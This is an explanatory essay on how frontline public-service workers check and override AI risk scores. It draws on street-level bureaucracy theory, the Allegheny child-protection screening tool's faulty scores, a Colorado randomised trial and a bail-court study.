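# Frontline workers as informal overseers of deployed AI

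## Frontline discretion, coping and the informal checking of AI

Police forces, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to score risks, raise alerts, match faces, recommend decisions and draft records. These tools usually give their output to a frontline worker, who decides what to do with it. Frontline workers are people who deliver a public service face to face or by phone, such as police officers, nurses and caseworkers. Some outputs are wrong, and the worker who receives one may be the only person who can notice the error before it affects a patient, a suspect or a family. Agencies do not always plan for this. Some of the checking is work that nobody assigned, recorded or paid for, which makes it hard to tell how much harm it prevents.

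In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a city's housing benefit office opens a claim that an AI tool has flagged as likely fraud because two households are claiming from one address. The caseworker grew up nearby and knows that the owner split the house into two flats last year. Office procedure is to suspend payment on any flagged claim until an investigator looks at it, which takes about six weeks. She leaves the payment running, phones the tenant for a copy of the lease, and closes the flag with the code "documents received". The tenant pays the rent on time and never hears about the flag.

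Her decision was an override because it departed from the tool's output. It was also informal oversight, which consists of checks that staff make without being assigned to, or well beyond what they were assigned. Formal oversight consists of checks that a law, contract or procedure assigns to a named role, with the time and authority to carry them out. The same phone call would have been formal oversight if the office had named her the reviewer of flagged claims, given her half an hour for each and let her cancel a flag on her own authority. The two can overlap in practice. A rule may require human oversight but leave the reviewer only two minutes per file, and if she spends forty, most of her checking is informal.

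### Why frontline work leaves gaps

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave what is still the standard account of the caseworker's situation, which is much older than the AI tool she uses. He grouped teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and legal aid lawyers as "street-level bureaucrats". All of them deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion, which is the room to choose among courses of action within the rules or where the rules leave gaps. They also tend to work with too few resources, vague or conflicting goals, results that are hard to measure, and clients who mostly cannot get the service elsewhere.

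Most of Lipsky's examples of the shortage involve haste. In one court that heard both felonies and misdemeanours, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Public defenders sometimes came to trial without having interviewed the client. A legal aid lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working on a dozen of their cases. People in these jobs often have no time to consider whether looking for more information would be worthwhile.

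More money does not reliably cure this, because demand for a public service tends to grow until it absorbs the supply. Lipsky compared this to the Long Island Expressway outside New York, where each new lane drew more drivers until the traffic jam returned. When cities introduced the 911 emergency number, they uncovered so much unmet demand for help that New York at one point campaigned for people to call it less. After Boston opened small neighbourhood city halls, complaints requesting city services rose by a third. The people already waiting for a service are outnumbered by those who come forward only when someone offers it. By one estimate from the late 1960s, the legal needs of America's poor called for 49,000 lawyers, while about 4,000 were doing the work.

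If Lipsky is right, the common hope that faster processing with AI will free staff to look harder at difficult cases may not be met. A tool that halves the time a caseworker spends on each claim may bring her twice as many claims. Lipsky doubted that relieving staff of routine tasks would do much to ease the tension in their work or improve their dealings with clients.

Frontline workers keep some discretion even under detailed rules. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so constantly that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones, and police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. A long rulebook can even give workers more choice, because someone has to decide which rules to apply. Lipsky gave three reasons why managers cannot eliminate discretion. Many situations, such as a bar fight, are too complicated for a set of instructions.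 Many tasks, such as teaching and sentencing, require a response to the particular person. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and clients' belief that workers can help them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) adds that public policies often have conflicting goals, which someone has to reconcile in each case.

An AI tool does not remove this need. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on an idea from the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who coined "street-level algorithm" for software that makes the kind of decision a street-level bureaucrat does. When a case is unlike any before, a person can stop and think about what the rule is for, but the algorithm produces an output anyway, sometimes an absurd one. It can improve only later, when it receives new data, so a worker has to deal with the case in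 the meantime.

Lipsky's best-known claim is that frontline workers' decisions, routines and ways of coping together "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a legislature promises every claimant an individual assessment but the office can manage only five minutes each, the policy in practice is a five-minute assessment. By the same reasoning, an agency's real policy on AI outputs is whatever its staff habitually do with them, and a procurement document or manual may be a poor guide to that.

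### Unsanctioned work that holds a service together

One of Lipsky's cases resembles the housing benefit example. Rules barred America's veterans' hospitals from treating outpatients, although many veterans needed treatment but not a bed. The one exception was that doctors could treat a veteran before an expected admission, for instance with blood tests ahead of surgery. Very few of the patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted. Doctors, it seems, were treating outpatients by pretending that they would soon be admitted. When the hospitals allowed outpatient care, one of them took on 148 outpatients in the first five months. Its pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73, and 51 people moved directly from the old list to the new programme.

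The doctors had corrected a bad rule in practice, but the files showed the hospital following it, so anyone who judged the rule by those files would have concluded that it worked. Lipsky thought that staff commonly develop practices that contradict agency policy but that the agency needs in order to function. Such practices can also seriously harm the people the agency serves. In Lipsky's own example, police supervisors overlook a degree of brutality because they think officers would otherwise refuse to risk assault.

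In *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), Pokharel, Das and Fowler restate the theory of frontline discretion in favourable terms for offices where an algorithm recommends who should get a service. In their account, workers override a recommendation when they judge, as professionals, that departing from it would meaningfully improve the outcome. Workers do this, but they also override recommendations to get home on time, avoid an argument or favour clients they like.

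### How workers cope

Researchers call these responses to pressure "coping". In psychology the word covers thoughts as well as actions. In *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015) narrowed it to what workers do when dealing with clients to master, tolerate or reduce the demands on them. They identified three families of behaviour in a systematic review of research published between 1981 and 2014.

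Workers who move towards clients bend or break rules for them, work overtime or spend their own resources. One social worker, for example, gave an unemployed client money for food. Workers who move away from clients avoid meaningful dealings with them by rationing time and services or by handling cases through routine. A common example is an official who says the office is very busy today and asks the client to return tomorrow. Workers who move against clients confront them, through aggression or by following rules rigidly, as when a teacher sends every pupil with a phone straight to the office.

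Tummers (2015), in *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances*, a policy brief from the same project, set out how the coping described in those studies divided by profession:

| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
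| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Tummers read these figures as evidence against the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat. They are for teachers and health staff, but less so for social workers and police officers, since well over half of the coping described in studies of those two groups moved away from clients or against them. The figures are shares of the coping that researchers chose to describe, so they don't measure how often a given officer or nurse copes in any of these ways.

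The closest parallel to AI in this older literature is a study by Tummers and Rocco (2015), *Serving Clients When the Server Crashes*. They interviewed workers who helped Americans enrol in health insurance under the Affordable Care Act while the enrolment systems were breaking down. Staff mostly moved towards clients, bending rules, working late and collaborating to get people covered. One worker had expected a routine job that would be over by January, but she and her colleagues became daily caseworkers and worked eighteen-hour days on little sleep, and some quit. Their work kept the policy going when its software failed, but no technology budget would have shown the strain on them.

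The same worker may help clients in some circumstances and not in others. *Handling stress during policy implementation* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2013) describes how Dutch insurance physicians coped after 2004, when they had to reassess some 340,000 recipients of disability benefit against stricter criteria in a short time. Some became less thorough, going through clients' problems less systematically and no longer consulting the family doctor or specialist. Others, under the same reform and deadline, said they had kept up the quality of their work, for instance because they talked to their manager.

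The same frontline workers can save themselves trouble in ways that sometimes harm clients and sometimes help them. According to *Organisational culture and trust as influences over the implementation of equity-oriented policy*, clerks in a South African hospital rarely told patients that they might be exempt from fees, because the exemption procedure was difficult and would hold up the queue. This cost poor patients money. But the clerks also occasionally broke the rules to exempt patients who had no proof of unemployment, since charging someone who was obviously out of work would only have added to the hospital's unpaid bills.

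In *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level*, Edri-Peer and Cohen (2025) reviewed 165 studies and found a fourth family of coping behaviour, "moving with clients", in which workers deliberately involve clients in the service, discussing decisions and cooperating with them to reach the policy's goals. Most coping behaviour was associated with features of the organisation and its environment. Personal factors, which the literature often stresses, were not associated with most coping behaviour.

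The same two researchers then reviewed 129 studies of how workers cope mentally, in *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026). The mechanisms they found include empathy, compassion, carefulness, cynical reasoning, emotional detachment, sorting clients into categories and moral licensing (treating one's past good conduct as permission for a lapse). Here personal factors did matter most, and the mechanisms were linked to behaviour such as rationing and aggression. The two findings are in slight tension. One possible explanation is that character shapes how a worker sees a client, while the workplace largely determines what she can do about it. If so, hiring conscientious people will not lead to much checking if their office gives them no time for it.

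### The same pressures with an AI tool

The coping families come from research on frontline work in general, so applying them to AI outputs is an inference. It is a fairly modest one, because an AI output is another demand on the worker's time and sometimes also a way to save time.

Moving towards the client would mean working around the output to help them. The housing caseworker did this when she left a payment running. Other workers might reword an entry to lower a risk score, or hold back a referral until the client can find a missing document. Most informal oversight probably happens this way, but working around a correct output out of sympathy introduces an error, and a falsified entry misinforms the next person who opens the file.

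Moving away would mean approving outputs by routine. On a day with sixty flags in the queue, the same caseworker might suspend all sixty claims without opening the files and still be following procedure. Moving against the client would mean using the score to justify telling the tenant that the system has found fraud and there is nothing to discuss, even with the lease on the desk. A computer-generated score makes a refusal easier to deliver and shifts the blame to a system the client cannot argue with.

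Moving with the client would mean going through the output together, with the caseworker telling the tenant what the tool has flagged and asking what is wrong with it. Clients often know the one fact that settles the matter, so this may be the easiest check available. But it requires a conversation with the client, which is among the first things an overloaded office cuts.

So pressure alone does not predict whether staff will catch errors. A worker with a heavy caseload has a reason to distrust a tool that makes extra work for her clients, but she has an equally good reason to accept its output and move on to the next case.

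### Trusting a tool too much, or too little

Automation bias is psychologists' term for misplaced trust in machines. It means relying on a tool's output, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence that the tool is wrong. In an error of commission, the worker acts on a wrong output. For example, a caseworker suspends a payment the tool flagged, although two leases in the file show that the flag is wrong. In an error of omission, the worker fails to act because the tool raised no flag, as when a caseworker passes a claim with a forged payslip. Omissions are much harder to study because the worker never disagreed with the tool, so there is no override to count and often no sign that anyone made a decision at all.

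Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject the outputs of a tool that is more accurate than their own judgment, typically after seeing it make a mistake. They tend to forgive a colleague the same mistake. A caseworker who once saw the tool wrongly flag a widow for fraud may ignore its next twenty flags, even if fifteen of them are correct.

How often staff agree with a tool does not show whether either tendency is present. If caseworkers accept 95 percent of outputs, they may be approving them without checking, or the tool may be right 95 percent of the time. The remedy also depends on why they accept them. Training, or a display that shows the evidence behind the flag, may help a worker who trusts the tool too much. A worker who doubts the output but approves it because forty people are waiting needs a shorter queue.

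### Measuring what the checking is worth

The way to find out whether staff are improving on a tool is to ask what would have happened without their interference. The obedience comparison sets what happened beside what would have happened had staff followed every output:

*harm avoided = harm had staff followed every output − harm that occurred*

Staff decisions differ from full obedience to the tool only where staff override it, so the value of their checking depends on all their overrides, including the mistaken ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the housing tool recommends "pay" or "suspend" on 1,000 claims and is wrong on 100 of them. Staff override 90 outputs, of which 60 were wrong and 30 were right. Full obedience would have produced 100 wrong decisions. The staff produced 70, made up of the 40 wrong outputs they let through and the 30 right ones they wrongly overrode. Their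 checking therefore reduced the number of wrong decisions by 30, half of what counting only their correct overrides would suggest. If wrongly paying a claim does more harm than wrongly suspending one, or the reverse, the calculation has to weight each error by the harm it does.

In real cases, it is seldom easy to compare what happened with what would have happened if workers had always obeyed the tool. When a worker sends an investigator to a home that the tool scored as safe, there is no record of what would have happened had nobody gone. Full obedience is also an extreme assumption. A supervisor, a judge or the client might have caught the error later, so the comparison can overstate what the frontline worker prevented. The comparison also measures staff only against the tool they were given. A tool can look dangerous under full obedience and harmless with good staff, yet still be worse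 than no tool.

To judge whether informal checking will still work next year, it helps to know who caught the error, what the catch depended on, whether anyone recorded it, and whether anyone could fix the tool as a result, none of which can be inferred from the size of the harm avoided.

In the housing office, the caseworker caught the error without any involvement from a supervisor, investigator or software vendor. She could do so because she had grown up near the house, had time to make a phone call and was willing to ignore the suspension rule. This safeguard is person-dependent, meaning that it works only while people with particular knowledge or willingness are present, and the office loses it if she moves to another job. The record shows a flag, a document and a closed case, much as the veterans' hospitals' lists showed patients awaiting admission. The people who maintain the tool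 would learn nothing from it and might well count the flag as a success. When another owner in the city splits a house into flats and both households claim, the tool will probably flag them too.

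## Hotline workers who corrected wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The housing caseworker corrected an output without recording the correction in the file. Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, did something similar on a large scale, and a software fault allowed researchers to measure it. For more than two years, the hotline's risk-scoring tool sometimes gave staff the wrong score for a family. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets of scores with the staff's decisions.

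### How a call becomes a score

A call screener takes reports that a child may be at risk, which the county calls referrals. For each one, she gathers what the county knows about the family and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar problems. These made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, so screeners have more time per case than most of the workers Lipsky described.

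The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has informed these choices since August 2016. In the first version, used until November 2018, the screener clicked a button and the tool searched a county database that links 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health care and the county jail. It entered more than 100 facts about each child into two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a judge would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covered 5 percent of past cases, so a 20 meant that the child's estimated risk was in the highest 5 percent.

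Screeners saw only the highest of these scores. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the tool's developers (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a referral in which an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. For these two children, the screener sees a single score of 15.

If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still screen the family out with a supervisor's approval. According to the county, supervisors made the final decision on every referral and had to justify rejecting a mandatory flag in writing. Rejecting the flag took more work than accepting it, but staff still rejected it in 39 percent of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. The county concluded that the extra step had raised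 agreement with the model only slightly.

### Two scores for the same family

Some scores were wrong because the tool's live database queries sometimes returned a zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a parent with several earlier referrals could enter the model as a parent with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recognised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that this created a natural experiment. Each referral had two scores, the one staff saw and the one the model produced from the correct inputs. If staff simply obeyed the tool, they would treat all families with a displayed score of 13 alike, whatever their correct scores. Researchers could not ethically set up such a test, because they would have to give staff wrong scores in real child protection cases.

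Some differences between the two scores came from updated information about the family rather than from the fault. After the call, for instance, the county may identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, and a recalculated score reflects the change.

In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, broke down 10,946 referrals from the tool's first seventeen months. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and right in 22 percent. Most errors were small, but a small error was enough to take a placement score below 18. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag, 1,958 did not, while only another 41 carried it wrongly. So the main danger was that staff would leave children at risk without a visit because the tool had not flagged the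 referral, which research on automation bias would call an error of omission.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

The 2020 study covered 11,802 referrals that staff could choose whether to screen in. Staff took the tool into account. The overall share they screened in stayed at about 45 percent, but among families with the highest correct placement scores it rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterwards.

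Hotline staff did not simply follow the tool. They screened in 66 percent of the referrals that carried the mandatory flag, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger for displayed scores between 11 and 15, where staff screened in almost 60 percent of the families whose risk the tool had understated, against about 30 percent of the others. Families who should have had the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

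The investigators who visit families never see the score, so their decisions are a partial check on the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened service cases for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated and for 15 percent of the others.

There is much less evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in families with overstated scores and families with correct scores at similar rates. The 57 percent figure must also be based on very few referrals, given that the later dataset contained only 41 wrong flags. In that dataset, staff seemed more likely to screen in a family with a wrong flag than a similar family without one, and investigations of the wrongly flagged families less often led to services. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, but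 Fogliato and colleagues could not confirm it with so few cases.

Staff decisions cannot be fully compared with obedience to the tool, because it made no recommendation about referrals below the flag threshold, but the missing flags give a sense of scale. In the later dataset, staff screened in about 77 percent of the referrals that should have carried the flag, and the rate was much the same whether or not the flag appeared. That implies roughly 1,500 investigations of families whose flag was missing. None of these would have happened if staff had treated a missing flag as a reason to screen out the referral. This figure is an upper limit on what their judgment prevented, because most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores and many investigations end without services.

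The comparison should also include mistaken overrides, and the county suspects there were some. Many of the flagged referrals that staff screened out involved older children and allegations that did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. Hospital records suggest that such children can be in danger. Among children who scored 20 for placement risk, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those who scored 1. But a child protection investigation may not be what a suicidal teenager needs, and the county thought other services might suit these children better.

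### Did staff notice that the scores were wrong?

Staff may not have "corrected" the scores in the sense of comparing them with the records and seeing a mismatch. A screener who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the records alone would still screen in more of the families with serious histories, whose risk a false zero tends to hide. Her decisions would therefore follow the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, and in the data she would seem to have corrected hundreds of errors that she never saw.

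Workers used the tool to some extent, but some came fairly close to ignoring it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle, where Allegheny's clearest result lies. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

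The later Allegheny study ran a regression on 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's launch, controlling for the correct score, the month, the individual screener and the type of allegation. The odds that staff would screen in a family were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. This is probably because the fault disproportionately affected families who were worse off in ways that staff could see, not because understating the risk made staff more likely to act. These families' odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened after an investigation were also nearly three times as high. The researchers could partly predict the errors from the features of a case, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

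This is good evidence that staff made good use of other information. It can't isolate how a wrong score affects a decision. Random assignment is better suited to that, as in the trial of a similar tool described in *Better Together?* (2025).

The correct score is itself an imperfect benchmark because it is only a prediction. At launch, when a randomly chosen child whom a judge later placed in care was compared with a randomly chosen child who stayed at home, the placement model gave the first the higher score about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Workers may therefore have been right to depart from the correct score or wrong to match it.

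Allegheny's staff also had unusual advantages. They could open the records that the faulty queries had misread, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Screeners who have only worked with a score might do worse.

### How the county found the fault

The county had assigned its staff to read the records and decide, which is formal oversight, but had not asked them to audit the tool's inputs. If they audited the inputs anyway, one would expect their complaints to have exposed the fault.

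The published accounts give little support to the claim that hotline workers discovered the fault in the risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote only that the fault was discovered some time after launch. Their later paper credits the county with the discovery but names no person or method. Both papers suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that they did not.

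In a survey for the county's evaluation of the launch, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technology staff, while others relied on the data they had. The evaluators ran their last survey in February 2017, six months after launch. But the Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reported that the county had confirmed to the Associated Press that the tool sometimes displayed wrong scores for more than two years. Some of the early complaints may have concerned other problems, such as duplicate identity numbers, which the county fixed in November 2016.

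The county's technical account gives its analysts a larger role. In it, the county admits that its original quality checks were inadequate and that analysts had to spot unusual inputs by hand. It also describes a programming error that could have produced the false zeros. The code for some variables searched the finished data tables, but at the time of the call the information was still in temporary tables, so the search would have found nothing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services does not say that this was the fault the researchers studied, so the connection is a plausible guess.

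On this evidence, staff probably compensated for the fault case by case without identifying it, perhaps because they expected to disagree with the score. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and did not account for context. That explanation applies equally to correct and faulty scores, so it gives no one a reason to report a fault. Compensating well may have prolonged the problem, because people are less likely to notice a fault that leads to few visibly bad decisions.

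The county fixed another early problem more quickly. At first the tool produced a score only if a child on the referral already had a county record, even when the parents had a long history. This left out many newborns, who are at especially high risk. The county changed the rule within four months, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Missing scores are easier to notice than wrong ones, which look the same as correct scores.

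The county learned from its staff when it asked for their views. They wanted the tool to take account of the current allegation, and the second version does. The designers also dropped the re-referral model, partly because staff often did not think the cases it scored highly were worth investigating. Some of those scores may have reflected custody disputes, in which people call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue. The county also added a way for workers to report scores that seem wrong, so analysts can count doubts that workers might otherwise keep to themselves.

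The workforce that made up for the tool's errors could also hide problems from the county. In late 2017, when some staff were on leave, others had left and calls were rising, screeners stopped following the full procedure and sorted referrals into three piles by how serious they sounded. Some referrals in the least serious pile waited a week or two before anyone ran the score, which then came out high. In the terms of the coping research, the screeners were moving away from clients. Frontline managers did not report what was happening, and the county had no monitoring that would have shown it. The county said it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It then gave the screeners extra support and began tracking how long referrals waited.

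### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Overrides can also change which families the county investigates. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compares staff decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and screened in every child with a high score. This is close to testing how much harm would have resulted from always obeying the tool, but the study measures racial disparity instead.

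After the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and supplied a new dataset, they ran everything again. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report both sets of results:

| | First analysis | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black / white children screened in | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
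| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool: Black / white children screened in | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

Both datasets support the main finding that the gap between Black and white children was less than half as large when workers made the decisions. The workers now appear slightly more accurate than the tool, where before the tool had appeared more accurate, and the researchers no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. An apparent ten-point rise in investigations after the tool's launch also disappeared.

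Acting alone, the tool might have investigated more children of both races, which could itself widen the gap, so Fogliato and colleagues had it pick the same total number of referrals as the staff did. The tool would have screened in 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest, while the staff screened in 62 and 53 percent. The staff's gap was smaller even though they responded to scores in much the same way for both groups. They also gave weight to other things.

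In the new data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points after it, too small a change to conclude that workers and tool together made screening more equal. The workers mostly kept out a disparity that the tool would have added. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate screening, since none of these figures show which children were in danger. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because they had never intended the tool to decide alone. That is true of any comparison with what would have happened if workers had always followed a tool, but this one still shows how much the outcome depended on the staff's freedom to disagree.

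### How screeners judge the score

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny's call screeners about the tool. According to the summary of their findings in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, the screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. They made a collaborative game of trying to learn more about it. This is a form of repair work, the effort staff put into making a tool fit the people and routines around it. It may have helped them notice odd scores, but it is hard to tell whether an odd score is wrong without knowing how the tool normally behaves.

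In the county's early surveys, screeners expressed similar doubts, and only half were confident that the tool could assess risk. They worried that it could not detect out-of-date information or account for services that were helping a family. More than 60 percent rarely or never searched the records further after a high score, mostly because they had already searched them or knew that the score came from the same data. If so, screeners guarded against wrong scores largely by reading the records first. An office that had staff read the records only after a high score, to save time, would lose that safeguard.

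Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, told the Associated Press that his team had little input into the tool's development. He also expected the families his team deals with to score higher than white middle-class families, who have less involvement with the public systems that supply the data.

### The tool since 2018

The second version, which replaced the first in November 2018, predicts only placement outside the home. It also changed what an override requires. Under a high-risk rule, the county investigates any referral that scores above 17 and includes a child under 16, unless a supervisor justifies a screen-out in writing. Under a low-risk rule, the default is to screen out a referral if it scores below 11 and every child is at least 12, and staff have to override that default to investigate. Vaithianathan and colleagues expected the high-risk rule to cover 24 percent of referrals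 and the low-risk rule 4 percent, with staff keeping full discretion over the other 72 percent. In 2019 the county was considering a stronger approach to get staff to agree with the tool more often at both extremes. It was also building an automatic check to alert analysts when an input changed suspiciously, because screeners' overrides had not been a good way to catch such changes.

WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh public radio station, carried an Associated Press report that people had filed several civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022. In May 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) published an overview of a second evaluation by Stanford researchers. The tool remains in use in late 2026. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as a support for professional judgment, with staff weighing the score alongside their own experience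 and clinical expertise.

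## Do staff overrides beat the algorithm? A child protection trial and a bail court

Allegheny's records show that hotline staff did not simply follow wrong scores, but they don't show whether children were safer as a result. Two careful studies by economists come closer to comparing staff decisions with obeying the tool, based on what later happened to the people concerned, and they reach opposite results. In a Colorado child protection agency, workers who could see a risk score protected children better than workers who could not, and there is no sign that obeying the score would have worked even better. In an American bail court, nine in ten judges did worse than the tool they were overriding.

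### A trial with and without the score

The Colorado study, *Better Together?*, is a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. It ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of the state's largest counties and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The tool had the same lead developer and 1-to-20 scale as Allegheny's, and predicted foster care placement within two years. Staff could look up the score for roughly half of the households, chosen at random. For the rest, the screen showed no score and staff decided as before.

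Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers, each with at least one supervisor, decided what to do about the reports that had arrived since the last meeting. One person read the allegation aloud, one looked up the family's records, and another took notes in a shared document. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require it. Teams wrote down a score in 73 percent of the cases where one was available, and some probably looked at scores without writing them down.

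The tool had no information about the current allegation. It summarised the family's history, nearly all of which staff could look up themselves. Before the trial, trainers used examples to show why staff could not decide a case on the score alone. Whatever the score, state law requires an investigation when a child with no history makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and rules one out when the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

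Children whose teams could see the score went on to have about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children, against 17 in the other group, or 21 percent fewer. If the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so this result is only suggestive. The evidence is somewhat stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group whose teams could see the score, which is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with the very worst hospital records was about 0.6 percent in that group, against 1.5 percent in the other.

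Teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated about 30 percent of cases, with or without the score. More surprisingly, they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. In both groups, the investigation rate was almost the same at every score, partly because the allegation mattered more than the history and partly because many high-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation.

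But teams with the score did choose better. Among the children they decided not to investigate, fewer came to harm afterwards. Among those they did investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent without the score. Teams with the score also wrote slightly more often in their notes about siblings, custody and how the present compared with the past. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". One plausible explanation is that the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving staff more attention for what was new.

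### Estimating decisions the tool never made

So the score improved the workers' decisions. Whether the workers improved on the score is a separate question, and the trial could not test it directly, since letting the tool decide alone would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills estimated the answer instead. They took the families whose scores staff had not seen, ranked the children by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. This put every child in one of four groups:

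| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Unknown, so try a range of values for how much a visit helps | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right corner favours the tool, because it ignores children whom a visit protected but the tool would have passed over. Even under this assumption, workers with the score did better on average than the tool alone would have, unless a visit reduces harm by an implausibly large amount, in which case the two were about level. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that obeying the score would probably not have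 protected children better.

A second calculation concerned a rule like Allegheny's mandatory flag. When teams had no score, the children scoring 20 whom they didn't investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, so a rule forcing a visit might have helped them. When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1, so most of the rule's potential benefit was already gone. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did, with no apparent extra benefit to them.

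The evidence about Black children is much weaker. Teams without the score investigated them at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap seemed to close for Black children at low predicted risk. But only 170 children in the trial, about 4 percent, were Black, and some of the groups compared included as few as 23 Black children.

The trial had other flaws. A coding error overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children, and their attempt to fix the error moved another 80 from the group without scores to the group with them. The researchers had registered the six hospital measures in advance, but not their method of combining them. They detected no effect on new reports to the agency or on removals from home, although the trial was too small to show much about removals. These problems don't overturn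 the main result, which held in most of the researchers' checks, but the trial needs repeating because it covered only one county and its statistics were borderline.

### The missing outcomes in a bail court

Bail judges fit Lipsky's description of street-level bureaucrats well. Soon after an arrest, the judge must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

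The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. Unlike the Colorado tool, it also recommended whether to release each defendant, and it favored release for all but about the riskiest 16 percent. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

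Missing data make it hard to tell whether these overrides were wise. When a judge jails a defendant the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have missed his court date or committed a new offence if released. The court learns about the judge's mistakes only when she releases someone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects most comparisons of staff with an algorithm, because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. The problem is severe here, since the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have offended or that none would have.

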